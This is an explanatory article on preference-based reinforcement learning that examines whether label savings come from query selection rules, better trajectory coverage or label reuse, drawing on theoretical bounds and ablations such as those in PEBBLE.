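# Whether label savings in preference learning come from query selection or from better trajectory coverage

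## How preference labels are used and where savings can arise

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent when nobody can write a good formula for the task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect as much reward as it can. Many goals are hard to express as a reward, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person who could not write a reward formula for either task can usually still watch two short clips and say which went better, and an agent can learn from those choices.

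Each choice takes human time. Contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Researchers have since proposed many ways to use fewer comparisons. Some methods use better ways to choose which comparisons to ask about. Others have the agent try more varied behaviour, so that there are more useful comparisons to choose from, or extract more information from each answer. New methods often do several of these at once, so it is unclear which change reduced the number of comparisons needed, and therefore what researchers should work on next.

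### The learning loop

Most methods in this field follow the same cycle:

1. The agent acts in its environment under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program draws pairs of segments from the stored behaviour. A segment is a short clip of the agent's states and actions, one to two seconds long in the original experiments.
3. A teacher says which segment of each pair is better. One such request is a query, and the answer is a label. The teacher may also call a tie, or decline to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
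4. The program fits a reward model to the labels collected so far. The reward model is a neural network that scores each step of behaviour, and fitting brings its scores into line with the teacher's choices.
5. The agent trains on those scores as if they were real rewards. Its behaviour changes, and the cycle starts again.

Collecting labels repeatedly during training is essential. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. On the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless identical volleys. The early clips had not included the behaviour that later needed judging.

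Step 4 needs a link between scores and choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of the reward model's scores over the steps of segment $A$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose the model scores the three steps of $A$ at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 1.2, and the three steps of $B$ at 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1, a total of 0.2. Then $P(A \succ B) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.22)$, or about 0.73. The prediction depends only on the gap between the totals, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.73. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the estimated chance that one beats the other.

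Fitting then becomes an exercise in classification. Let $y$ be 1 if the teacher picked $A$, 0 if the teacher picked $B$ and 0.5 for a tie. The program adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labels, as small as possible:

$$L = -\big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big].$$

In the example the loss is 0.31 if the teacher picks $A$, as predicted, and 1.31 if the teacher picks $B$. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap $R(A) - R(B)$ is $P(A \succ B) - y$. Its magnitude is 0.27 for the expected answer and 0.73 for the surprising one, so the surprising answer changes the model more. If the model had already put the probability at 0.99, the magnitude for the expected answer would have been 0.01 and the query would have been nearly wasted, which is the basic argument for choosing queries with care.

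### Stored experience and the candidate pool

The program stores the agent's states, actions and scores in a replay buffer. An on-policy algorithm learns only from what the current policy has just done, then discards that experience. An off-policy algorithm also keeps and reuses older experience, so it needs far less interaction with the environment to make the same progress.

Christiano and colleagues chose on-policy algorithms because the reward model keeps changing, so old experience has scores from outdated versions of it. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made off-policy learning workable by rescoring everything in the buffer with the newest reward model. This step, called relabelling, requires no further human input.

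More importantly here, the buffer also normally supplies the candidate pool, meaning all the behaviour from which queries can be drawn at a given moment. In the standard procedure set out in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of preference-learning methods, an on-policy learner empties the buffer after every iteration, while an off-policy learner keeps its contents. Switching the learning algorithm can therefore change what the teacher sees, even if nobody meant to change the queries.

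### Selection rules

A selection rule decides which pairs in the candidate pool go to the teacher. The simplest rule is uniform sampling, which picks pairs at random and serves as the baseline for the others. The other rules usually draw a large random batch of pairs, rate each pair and keep the highest-rated ones. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they showed to the teacher.

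Disagreement sampling uses an ensemble, typically three reward models trained side by side. Each model predicts $P(A \succ B)$ for every pair in the batch, and the method keeps the pairs whose predictions vary most. Entropy sampling needs only one prediction per pair. It keeps the pairs with the highest value of $-P \log P - (1-P)\log(1-P)$, which peaks at $P = 0.5$, where the model rates both options as equally likely to be preferred. Both methods are commonly called uncertainty sampling, but they can rate the same pair very differently. If three models predict 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, they disagree strongly, and either label will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. If all three predict 0.50, the variance is zero but the entropy is at its maximum.

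*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) objects that entropy sampling favors the pairs people find hardest to judge. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 0.5 means that the two segments have equal total scores, so entropy measures how random the answer should be rather than how little the model knows. The objection is sound when the scores are roughly right. Early in training they are not, and a prediction of 0.5 may only mean that the model has not yet learned to tell the segments apart.

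Coverage-based selection chooses pairs that differ from one another, without using the reward model. The version that Lee and colleagues tested in *B-Pref* joins the states of both segments into one list of numbers, so that each pair becomes a point in space. It then chooses centre points one at a time, keeping the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest centre as small as possible. Hybrid rules first shortlist uncertain pairs, then choose pairs spread across that shortlist.

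Researchers use the word "coverage" for two different things. One is the selection rule just described. The other is pool coverage, which is how much of the relevant range of behaviour the pool contains. Lee and colleagues mean pool coverage when they write in *PEBBLE* that an untrained agent has poor "state coverage". If a simulated walker has so far only fallen over, a coverage-based rule can pick out the most varied falls on record, but no rule can find a clip of walking, because the pool contains none. The term has been used loosely in machine learning before. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) admit that Steinhardt had once used "coverage" as an explanation without defining it.

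### Three sources of savings

Ordinary active learning chooses which examples to label from a given set of unlabelled examples. An agent that learns from preferences also influences what data exist, as the survey notes. Label savings can arise in three places: which data are produced, which of them are labelled, and how the labels are used.

The first possible source of savings is a better candidate pool. One way to get it is exploration pretraining, in which the agent first seeks out varied states without labels or task reward. Another is to train several agents that behave differently. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) argue in *PB²* that a single policy trained against the current reward model produces increasingly similar segments, so comparing them gives the reward model less and less information. If they are right, the pool limits what query selection can achieve.

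A better selection rule chooses the most informative queries from the existing pool. Besides uncertainty and variety, designers have tried favouring clips from the recent policy, clips of decent quality and pairs that are easy to judge. According to the survey, the choice among rules is still an open question, and random selection has sometimes been competitive.

Label reuse covers any method that gets more learning from the same labels, including relabelling, pseudo-labelling and augmentation. Relabelling updates the rewards for all of the agent's past experience using the reward model trained on the newest labels. Pseudo-labelling uses the reward model to assign preferences to unlabelled pairs when it is confident enough. Augmentation makes altered copies of labelled pairs.

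*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work similarly, into query selection, improvements to policy learning and expansion of the labels, though it puts both exploration pretraining and relabelling under policy learning. The categories overlap. Relabelling makes off-policy learning practical, and off-policy learning keeps old experience in the buffer, which changes the pool of candidate queries.

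### How to tell the sources apart

Attributing a saving to one source requires varying that source while holding the other two fixed. Comparisons between whole methods rarely do this. *PEBBLE*, for instance, differed from its main baseline in exploration pretraining, off-policy learning with relabelling, and its selection rule. Lipton and Steinhardt describe this as a general failing of machine learning papers. They note that when a paper proposes many changes, a single one sometimes accounts for the whole gain, yet readers come away thinking that all were necessary. The usual remedy is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures how much performance drops.

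Christiano and colleagues ran one ablation of their method with random queries and another with a single reward model in place of the ensemble. The random-query ablation isolates the effect of the selection rule. The single-model ablation also had to use random queries, because disagreement between models can't be measured with only one, so it changes two things at once and doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble.

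Interactions are a further complication. Write $J(p, s)$ for the agent's final performance with pool $p$ and selection rule $s$, with label reuse and the number of queries held constant. Take some invented success rates. The plain pool with random queries gives 40%, a better rule alone gives 45%, a better pool alone gives 60%, and both together give 80%. Selection is then worth 5 points on the poor pool and 20 points on the rich one. The interaction is the difference between those two gains:

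$$\big[J(p', s') - J(p', s)\big] - \big[J(p, s') - J(p, s)\big] = 15,$$

where $p'$ and $s'$ are the improved pool and rule. An experiment on the poor pool alone would have dismissed selection, and one on the rich pool alone would have overrated it as a general remedy. Ni and colleagues provide something close to the full four-way comparison. They tested a new selection rule and a new exploration bonus separately and together on six robot-arm tasks. Each helped by itself and the combination learned fastest, but the selection rule did most of the work on one task (turning a door lock) and exploration did well on another (pressing a handle).

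Even a carefully designed experiment cannot hold the pool strictly fixed while the training loop is running. A different selection rule yields different labels, which change the reward model, then the policy and, some thousands of steps later, the behaviour in the buffer. An experimenter can fix how the agent explores, but part of a selection rule's measured benefit may still come from a better pool. Offline experiments avoid this problem because all queries come from a dataset recorded in advance. *OPRIDE* (2026) compares selection rules in that setting with only ten queries per task. However, offline experiments cannot measure the value of exploration.

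### The usual test bed

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite mainly has tasks in which a simple body must balance, reach, walk or run. Nearly all of its rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, *DeepMind Control Suite*, 2018). The two-legged "cheetah", for example, earns a tenth of its forward speed in metres per second, capped at 1. Test episodes last 1,000 steps, so the return (the total reward of an episode) runs from 0 to 1,000.

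Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Raw reward is a poor measure of whether the arm has completed a task, so *Meta-World* (2019) defines a success test for each one, and papers report the success rate. Comparisons across papers need some caution because McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the maintainers had at some point replaced the reward functions without documenting it. On one task, the reward for success was about 1,200 per step in the old version and is 10 in the new one. Such a change also affects the labels in preference experiments, since the teacher usually bases its answers on that reward.

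That teacher is usually a program rather than a person. This scripted teacher adds up the true reward of each segment, which the agent never sees, and picks the segment with the higher total. It answers instantly and for free, so researchers can repeat a training run five or ten times and then measure the agent against the true reward. In *B-Pref*, the walking tasks use 50-step segments and budgets of 500 to 2,000 queries, while the arm tasks use 25-step segments and budgets of 10,000 or 20,000 queries.

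Papers usually report return or success at a fixed number of queries, but label savings are measured by comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same performance. A gap of a few points in success can correspond to a large saving where the curve of success against queries is flat, or to almost none where it is steep. Ni and colleagues report both measures on the door-lock task, where their full method came close to 100% success with 250 queries, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

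Scripted teachers approximate human ones better in some cases than in others. On the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, and on one task they did better. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average score over seven datasets was 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels, although on one walking dataset it fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Scripted teachers also favour some selection rules over others. A perfect scripted teacher can correctly rank two segments with almost equal rewards, so its labels stay accurate even when a rule repeatedly selects such pairs. The same rule might do worse with people, who make mistakes on these pairs.

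## What mathematical guarantees say about coverage and selection

Suppose the reward depends on two features, a walker's speed and its uprightness. For simplicity, suppose also that the two segments in any candidate pair differ in only one of these features. A share $p$ of the pairs in the pool differ in uprightness and the rest in speed. The designer wants $n$ labels on each feature, because the error in a feature's estimated weight shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

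Under uniform sampling, about one query in $1/p$ concerns uprightness, so $n$ uprightness labels take about $n/p$ queries. (This holds for $p$ up to 0.5. Above that, speed is the rare feature.) A balanced selector, which asks about the two features in turn, needs $2n$. For $n = 100$ the numbers are:

| Share of pairs that differ in uprightness | Queries, uniform sampling | Queries, balanced selector | Saving from selection |
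|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | none |
| 0.25 | 400 | 200 | twofold |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 200 | tenfold |
| 0 | impossible | impossible | none |

The saving is a factor of $1/(2p)$, so it grows as the pool becomes more lopsided. If the pool has no uprightness pairs, no selection rule works. Exploration that raises $p$ from 0.05 to 0.25 saves 1,600 queries under uniform sampling and none under balanced selection. So exploration and selection are largely substitutes as long as the pool has some uprightness pairs.

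The example favours the selector by assuming that it can identify which feature a pair differs in before anyone has labelled the pair, and that it has 100 different uprightness pairs to query. At $p = 0.05$, the agent must already have generated about 2,000 pairs to supply those 100, even though selection reduces how many the teacher has to label.

The theory extends this counting to any number of features. Write $z$ for the difference between the feature totals of two segments, and add up the labelled pairs in a matrix $V = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, where the constant $\lambda > 0$ keeps the matrix invertible. The uncertainty about a new pair is then

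$$\|z\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top V^{-1} z}.$$

In the walker example, $m$ uprightness labels reduce the uncertainty about an uprightness pair to $1/\sqrt{\lambda + m}$. Without any uprightness labels, it stays at $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, however many speed labels the teacher provides. Most of the results below use some version of this uncertainty.

### Error bounds on a fixed dataset

When all the behaviour comes from a dataset recorded in advance, the guarantees separate errors due to the data from errors due to the labels. *OPRIDE* proves that, up to constants and logarithms, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most

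$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\dagger}}{N(1-\gamma)^2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\, d_E}{K(1-\gamma)}}.$$

$N$ is the size of the dataset and $K$ is the number of queries. The coverage coefficient $C^{\dagger}$ measures how much larger value errors can be on a policy's own behaviour than on the recorded data. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, and $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to infer reward gaps from choices. The eluder dimension $d_E$ is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which no pair's answer can be determined from the answers to earlier pairs. More queries shrink only the term with $K$. Once that term is small, the guarantee improves only with more data or better coverage.

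The theorem applies to an idealised procedure that runs two chosen policies to produce each query. The program in the experiments picks pairs from the recorded dataset instead, so poor coverage can also limit what it learns from the labels.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) derives a similar split for a more informative kind of label, the numerical reward of a single recorded step. Its label term is the reward model's uncertainty averaged over the states that an optimal policy would visit. Uncertainty about other states doesn't add to this term, so a good selection rule should ignore it. The term also depends on coverage, because if the optimal policy relies on a feature that never appears in the dataset, no choice of labels will reduce the uncertainty about that feature.

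They tested their selection rule in small artificial environments built to satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly, with eight known features and 4,096 recorded steps from a policy that explored little. With 48 states, the rule needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the performance available with every step labelled, while uniform sampling needed 132. With 32 states, the rule needed 12 labels and uniform sampling needed 36. Selection therefore reduced the number of labels by a factor of eleven in one environment and three in another of the same design. Based on the walker example, this is the kind of variation to expect between pools with different rare features.

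### Building the pool before asking

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts coverage that an agent inherits from recorded data with coverage that it builds. An agent that explores without a reward pays an upfront cost in interaction, and can then use the same data for any reward that comes later. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bring this idea to preference learning with an algorithm called REGIME:

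1. The agent explores without any reward and learns a model of the dynamics, meaning how actions change states.
2. The program uses this model to predict the average features $\hat\phi(\pi)$ that each policy $\pi$ would produce. It picks the two policies whose difference is least covered so far, by maximising $\|\hat\phi(\pi^0) - \hat\phi(\pi^1)\|_{V^{-1}}$. It then adds this difference to $V$, as if a teacher had already labelled it, and repeats the search until it has $N$ pairs of policies.
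3. The agent runs each pair of policies in the real environment, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories (whole episodes, in place of short segments).
4. Only now does a teacher label the $N$ pairs.
5. The program fits the reward weights to the labels and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward.

The program can plan all the comparisons in advance because $V$ depends only on the features of the pairs, not on the teacher's answers. If the walker's uprightness has never varied, step 2 will search for two policies that would make it vary.

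Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best one if the number of labels is at least about

$$N \approx \left(\frac{\kappa\, d}{\epsilon}\right)^2 H^5 R^4 B^2 \,\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Halving the permitted shortfall $\epsilon$ quadruples the number of labels, and so does doubling the number of features $d$. The horizon $H$, the number of steps in an episode, appears in the formula because the reward may weigh features differently at each step. $B$ limits the size of the reward weights, and $R$ limits the size of the features. The formula sets $\lambda$ to $4HR^2$, the smallest value the theorem allows, and leaves out constants. The failure probability $\delta$ has little effect because it appears only inside a logarithm.

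The factor $\kappa$ can be much larger than the other factors. It is the largest value, over possible gaps $x$ in total reward, of $2 + e^x + e^{-x}$, the reciprocal of the Bradley-Terry curve's slope. This expression equals 4 at a gap of 0 and about 22,000 at a gap of 10. When one trajectory is much better than another, the teacher nearly always picks it, so the answers reveal almost nothing about the size of the gap. Zhan and colleagues reduce $\kappa$ in a variant where the teacher compares two actions in the same state. The factor then depends on how much a single action can change the total reward, which is usually far less than the reward of a whole episode. But the teacher has to judge each action by what would follow under optimal play.

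REGIME's label bound does not depend on the number of states or actions, because the agent learns the dynamics by acting, which requires no labels. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues requires a label for every pair of trajectories it collects, including those used to learn the dynamics. Zhan and colleagues' comparison puts its requirement at about $(|S|^2|A|d + \kappa^2 d^2)/\epsilon^2$ labels, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. REGIME collects as many trajectories but needs only $\kappa^2 d^2/\epsilon^2$ labels.

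The size of this saving depends on $\kappa$. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 features and total rewards between 0 and 1, $\kappa$ is about 5.1, and the two numerators are about 402,600 and 2,600. If total rewards range up to 10 instead, both numerators are near 49 billion and there is almost no saving. These figures leave out constants, so only the contrast between the two cases is meaningful.

The REGIME theorem supports exploration combined with deliberate selection, even though the algorithm explores before it requests any labels. Step 2 chooses the comparisons as it generates them, and the teacher labels every pair that step 3 collects, so no surplus pool is left to sample from uniformly. The theorem doesn't show that exploration followed by random queries, which is closer to exploration pretraining in practice, would do as well.

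Step 2 is also impractical as written. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that this kind of maximisation over policies is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that when labels arrive in rounds, a suitable sampling distribution computed before training can guarantee near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. An earlier method needed more rounds as the number of features grew, and had to recompute its exploration policy after each round.

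### When random queries fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) make the strongest formal case for selection in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. They consider a fixed set of prompts for a language model, with a known set of responses to each, so no exploration is involved. They construct a problem on which choosing prompts at random fails.

There are $N$ prompts, each with a better response $a$ and a worse response $a'$. The true reward weights are $\theta^* = \alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The two responses differ by $z = (1, 0)$ on all prompts but one, and by $z_b = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the remaining prompt. The true reward of $a$ is therefore higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

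The learner draws $T$ prompts at random, with $T$ much smaller than $N$. It probably never draws the odd prompt, since the chance of missing it every time is $(1-1/N)^T$. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, which makes the teacher pick $a$ with probability $1-1/N$ on each query, so all $T$ answers probably agree. The learner then has evidence only that the first feature is good. The best-fitting weights of permitted size are $\hat\theta = (\alpha, 0)$, which give the second feature no weight. On the odd prompt, the predicted difference is $-\alpha/2$, so the learner picks the wrong response and loses $\alpha/2$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 queries, the probability of this is at least 98%, and the loss is about 9.2.

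This is the walker example with $p = 1/N$ and an added difficulty. The common pairs give no information about the second feature, and the odd prompt scores badly on the first, so the learner is confidently wrong where it has no data. The result also depends on measuring performance by the worst prompt, as Das and colleagues do. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss would be less than 0.001. The gap is constant only in the sense that, for any budget, uniform sampling fails on some large enough problem, but on any one problem a large enough random sample would eventually include the odd prompt.

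Their own rule, Active Preference Optimization (APO), queries the prompt and pair of responses with the greatest uncertainty. On the hard problem it would reach the odd prompt by its second query at the latest, because one ordinary query lowers the uncertainty along the first feature but not the second. Das and colleagues prove that APO's loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ in general, but their bound includes a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. On this problem $\kappa$ is at least about $N$, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything when $T$ is well below $N$. APO's advantage here follows from tracing the rule by hand rather than from the theorem.

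Spreading labels over all uncertain directions can itself be wasteful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example with $d$ separate features, where one has a small weight $\epsilon$ and the rest have a weight of 1. A rule like APO's queries every feature equally until the sign of the small weight is clear, which takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. A rule that drops each feature once its sign is clear needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Even the better rule uses half its labels on a feature where a mistake would matter little.

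### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

A selection rule can also skip some queries. In each round of the algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023), the agent runs its newest policy and the previous one to produce two trajectories. The algorithm then draws pairs of reward models at random from those that fit the labels so far, and calculates how much their estimates of the reward gap between the trajectories differ on average. It queries the teacher only if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$.

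For a fixed threshold, the number of queries stays bounded, up to logarithms, however long the agent runs. The tradeoff is higher regret, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with acting optimally throughout. With a threshold of $\epsilon = T^{-\beta}$, for $\beta$ between 0 and ½, regret grows as $T^{1-\beta}$ and queries as $T^{2\beta}$. Over 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants, raising $\beta$ from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac12$ cuts regret from 1,000 to 100 but increases queries from 100 to 10,000.

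Wu and Sun cite a matching lower bound that Sekhari and colleagues proved for a simpler setting. In the worst case, no selection rule can improve how the tradeoff between queries and regret scales with $T$. Better selection can still reduce other factors, such as the dependence on the number of features, and these may matter more in practice.

Besides the threshold, the algorithm relies on random noise in the estimated rewards and values, which makes the agent try varied behaviour. Without this noise, there would be few uncertain pairs to ask about. Wu and Sun also recommend comparing a new policy with an older one, which avoids the near-identical pairs that Driss and colleagues warn about.

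### Random exploration with designed queries

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues build the pool and select queries from it in separate steps, both of which are practical to run. To build the pool, their algorithm randomly draws a reward function from those still plausible, trains a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning, and records a pair of trajectories, one from this policy and one from a reference policy. This replaces REGIME's intractable search. In the version meant only to find a good final policy, the number of rounds grows as $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$, which has one more factor of $d$ and one fewer of $\kappa$ than REGIME's label bound.

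*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, also explores by random draws, but starts from an existing, possibly biased preference dataset. It proves the first Bayesian guarantees on the quality of the final policy in preference-based reinforcement learning.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues collect trajectory pairs in a batch until labelling them all would increase the determinant of $V$, a measure of total information, by a set factor. They then choose queries by greedy D-optimal design, which adds one pair at a time to the query list, always the pair that raises the determinant most. The selection stops when labelling the pairs on the list would provide as much information, by this measure, as labelling every pair in the batch once.

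Suppose the design step is applied on its own to 100 pairs from the walker example at $p = 0.05$, with no earlier labels and $\lambda = 1$. Labelling every pair once gives a determinant of $(1+95)(1+5) = 576$, with 5 labels going to uprightness. The design reaches $(1+23)(1+23) = 576$ with 46 labels, 23 of them for uprightness. But the batch has only five uprightness pairs, so the teacher must judge each of them four or five times. Repeats are useful if the teacher's answers vary at random, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, but not if a perfect scripted teacher gives the same answer every time.

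The theorem for the combined algorithm guarantees only that designed queries increase regret by at most a constant factor, and in the worst case the number of queries still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Evidence that designed queries save labels comes from a simulation in which a cart balances a pole, with a scripted teacher and ten runs per method. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compared the batched algorithm with and without the design step. Both versions performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but the version with designed queries needed markedly fewer labels, and no version used more than 150. Because both versions used the same exploration method, the comparison isolates the effect of query selection, though only on one very easy task.

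### Coverage conditions for language models

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training a language model on the same fixed set of preference labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the model's response probabilities directly from the labelled pairs. The online method first fits a reward model to those pairs. The language model then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them without any new labels. A KL divergence penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, the reference model.

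Song and colleagues define two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires that, for every possible policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

Global coverage requires that no policy give any response more than $C$ times the probability that the reference model gives it. For every response $y$, there is a policy that always gives $y$, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a set KL divergence of the reference model, so its constant is never larger and may be much smaller. DPO provably needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for the online method.

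The proof uses a case with three responses, of which the reference model produces only the first two. DPO treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of a response, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the implied rewards of the first two responses are each too low by 0.01. Their probabilities then shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and the other 9.5% of the probability goes to the third response, which no one has judged. The KL penalty for producing a response that the reference model never gives is infinite, so this policy is infinitely bad even though it fits the rewards of the first two responses almost perfectly.

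The proof shows that such a policy is compatible with the labels, but DPO might not find it in practice. Real language models give almost every response some small probability, which makes the penalty large rather than infinite. The online method avoids the problem because it samples from the model it is training and applies the penalty to those samples. It also requires the reward model's scores to be bounded, because an unbounded score for the third response would cause the same failure.

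In both cases the bound on the shortfall has the form $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. The coverage term $C$ multiplies the labelling error, whereas the *OPRIDE* bound adds the two. If $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of labels, the number needed for a given performance grows as $C^2$, so halving $C$ cuts it to a quarter. A selection rule that lowers $\varepsilon$ would reduce that number further, so better coverage and better selection reinforce each other under this bound.

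### Why the guarantees transfer poorly to neural networks

Most of these results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The program can then calculate $V$ before anyone answers a question, and an uncovered direction has an exact meaning. A neural reward model learns its features from the labels, so what counts as uncovered changes during training. Das and colleagues suggest taking the features from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Their theory applies if preference training changes only the last layer.

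Linearity also makes coverage easier to achieve. The pool has to vary in every feature, but it need not contain good behaviour. If some clips show a slow walker at different angles and others show a stooped walker at different speeds, a linear learner can work out that walking fast and upright is best without having seen it. Song and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how fine-tuned models can improve on every response in their training data. A neural network may generalise this way too, but these theorems don't guarantee it, so in practice the pool may need examples much closer to the behaviour the designer wants.

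The eluder dimension extends some of the theory beyond linear rewards. Wu and Sun use it for a second algorithm, which has the same trade-off between regret and queries. The extension is useful only if the dimension is small. Their examples of this are linear models, generalised linear models and certain kernel methods, and don't include deep networks.

The guarantees also assume near-perfect optimisation. REGIME searches over all pairs of policies, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume a reinforcement learning method that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward. If training often gets stuck, the agent may never produce the behaviour that the theory assumes is in the pool. The selection rule would then have nothing useful to choose, even with correct uncertainty estimates.

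Rules derived from linear theory can work outside it. Zhang and colleagues also tested their rule on the simulated cheetah, using features learned by a network. To reach 95% of full-label performance, the rule needed labels for 0.71% of the states in the dataset, while uniform sampling needed 7.06%. To reach 80%, they needed 0.30% and 0.36%, so nearly all of the saving came between 80% and 95%.

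## Removing exploration pretraining and relabelling one at a time

PEBBLE's exploration pretraining is a practical counterpart to REGIME's exploration phase. Lee and colleagues combined it with off-policy learning and relabelling, and tested what each technique added. Later researchers have often built on the combination without varying it. *PRIMT* (2025), for example, uses PEBBLE's pretraining and relabelling in every method it compares, so its results can't show how much either contributes.

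### How PEBBLE works

During pretraining, the agent earns a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. This reward is meant to maximise the entropy of the states the agent visits, $\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)]$, where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Entropy is high when the visits are spread out.

Estimating this density directly is hard when a state consists of many numbers, so the program works from distances. Suppose the buffer holds $N$ states, each a list of $q$ numbers, and let $d$ be the distance from $s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $d$ around $s$ contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, so the density there is roughly $k$ divided by $N$ times the ball's volume. The volume is proportional to $d^q$, which gives

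$$-\log p(s) \approx q \log d + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every state. Only $d$ differs between states, so PEBBLE uses its logarithm as the reward:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \|s_t - s_t^k\|,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s_t$ in the buffer. A state at distance 10 from that neighbour earns 2.3, one at distance 1 earns 0, and one at distance 0.1 earns −2.3. (The program then divides by a running estimate of the reward's standard deviation.) As the agent revisits a region, the neighbours there get closer and the reward falls, so the agent has to move on. Lee and colleagues took this reward from *Behavior From the Void* (2021), which proposed it for pretraining agents that learn from images.

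The full method has four steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps, which is ten episodes on the walking tasks, and stores everything it does in the replay buffer.
2. The program picks pairs of segments from the buffer, the teacher labels them, and the program fits an ensemble of three reward models.
3. The new reward model rescores the entire buffer, including the exploration phase.
4. The agent trains on these scores with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, while it continues to act. On the walking tasks, the program returns to step 2 every 20,000 steps until the labels run out.

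Relabelling (step 3) is needed because SAC learns from stored scores, which become outdated as the reward model changes. SAC trains a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward after an action, towards the target $\hat r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. Here $\hat r$ is the stored score, $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Suppose an early reward model gave an action 0.6 and the newest one gives it −0.2. If the buffer keeps the old score, the target is too high by 0.8. If every later step has the same error, the total error is $0.8/(1-0.99) = 80$.

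### The ablation on Quadruped-walk

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling and exploration pretraining on Quadruped-walk, where a four-legged body must learn to walk, using 1,400 queries and ten runs per version. They started with neither, then added relabelling, then pretraining. Relabelling clearly improved performance. Adding pretraining sped up learning and raised final performance further. They published the results as learning curves without a table of values, so the ranking of the three versions is more certain than the size of either gain.

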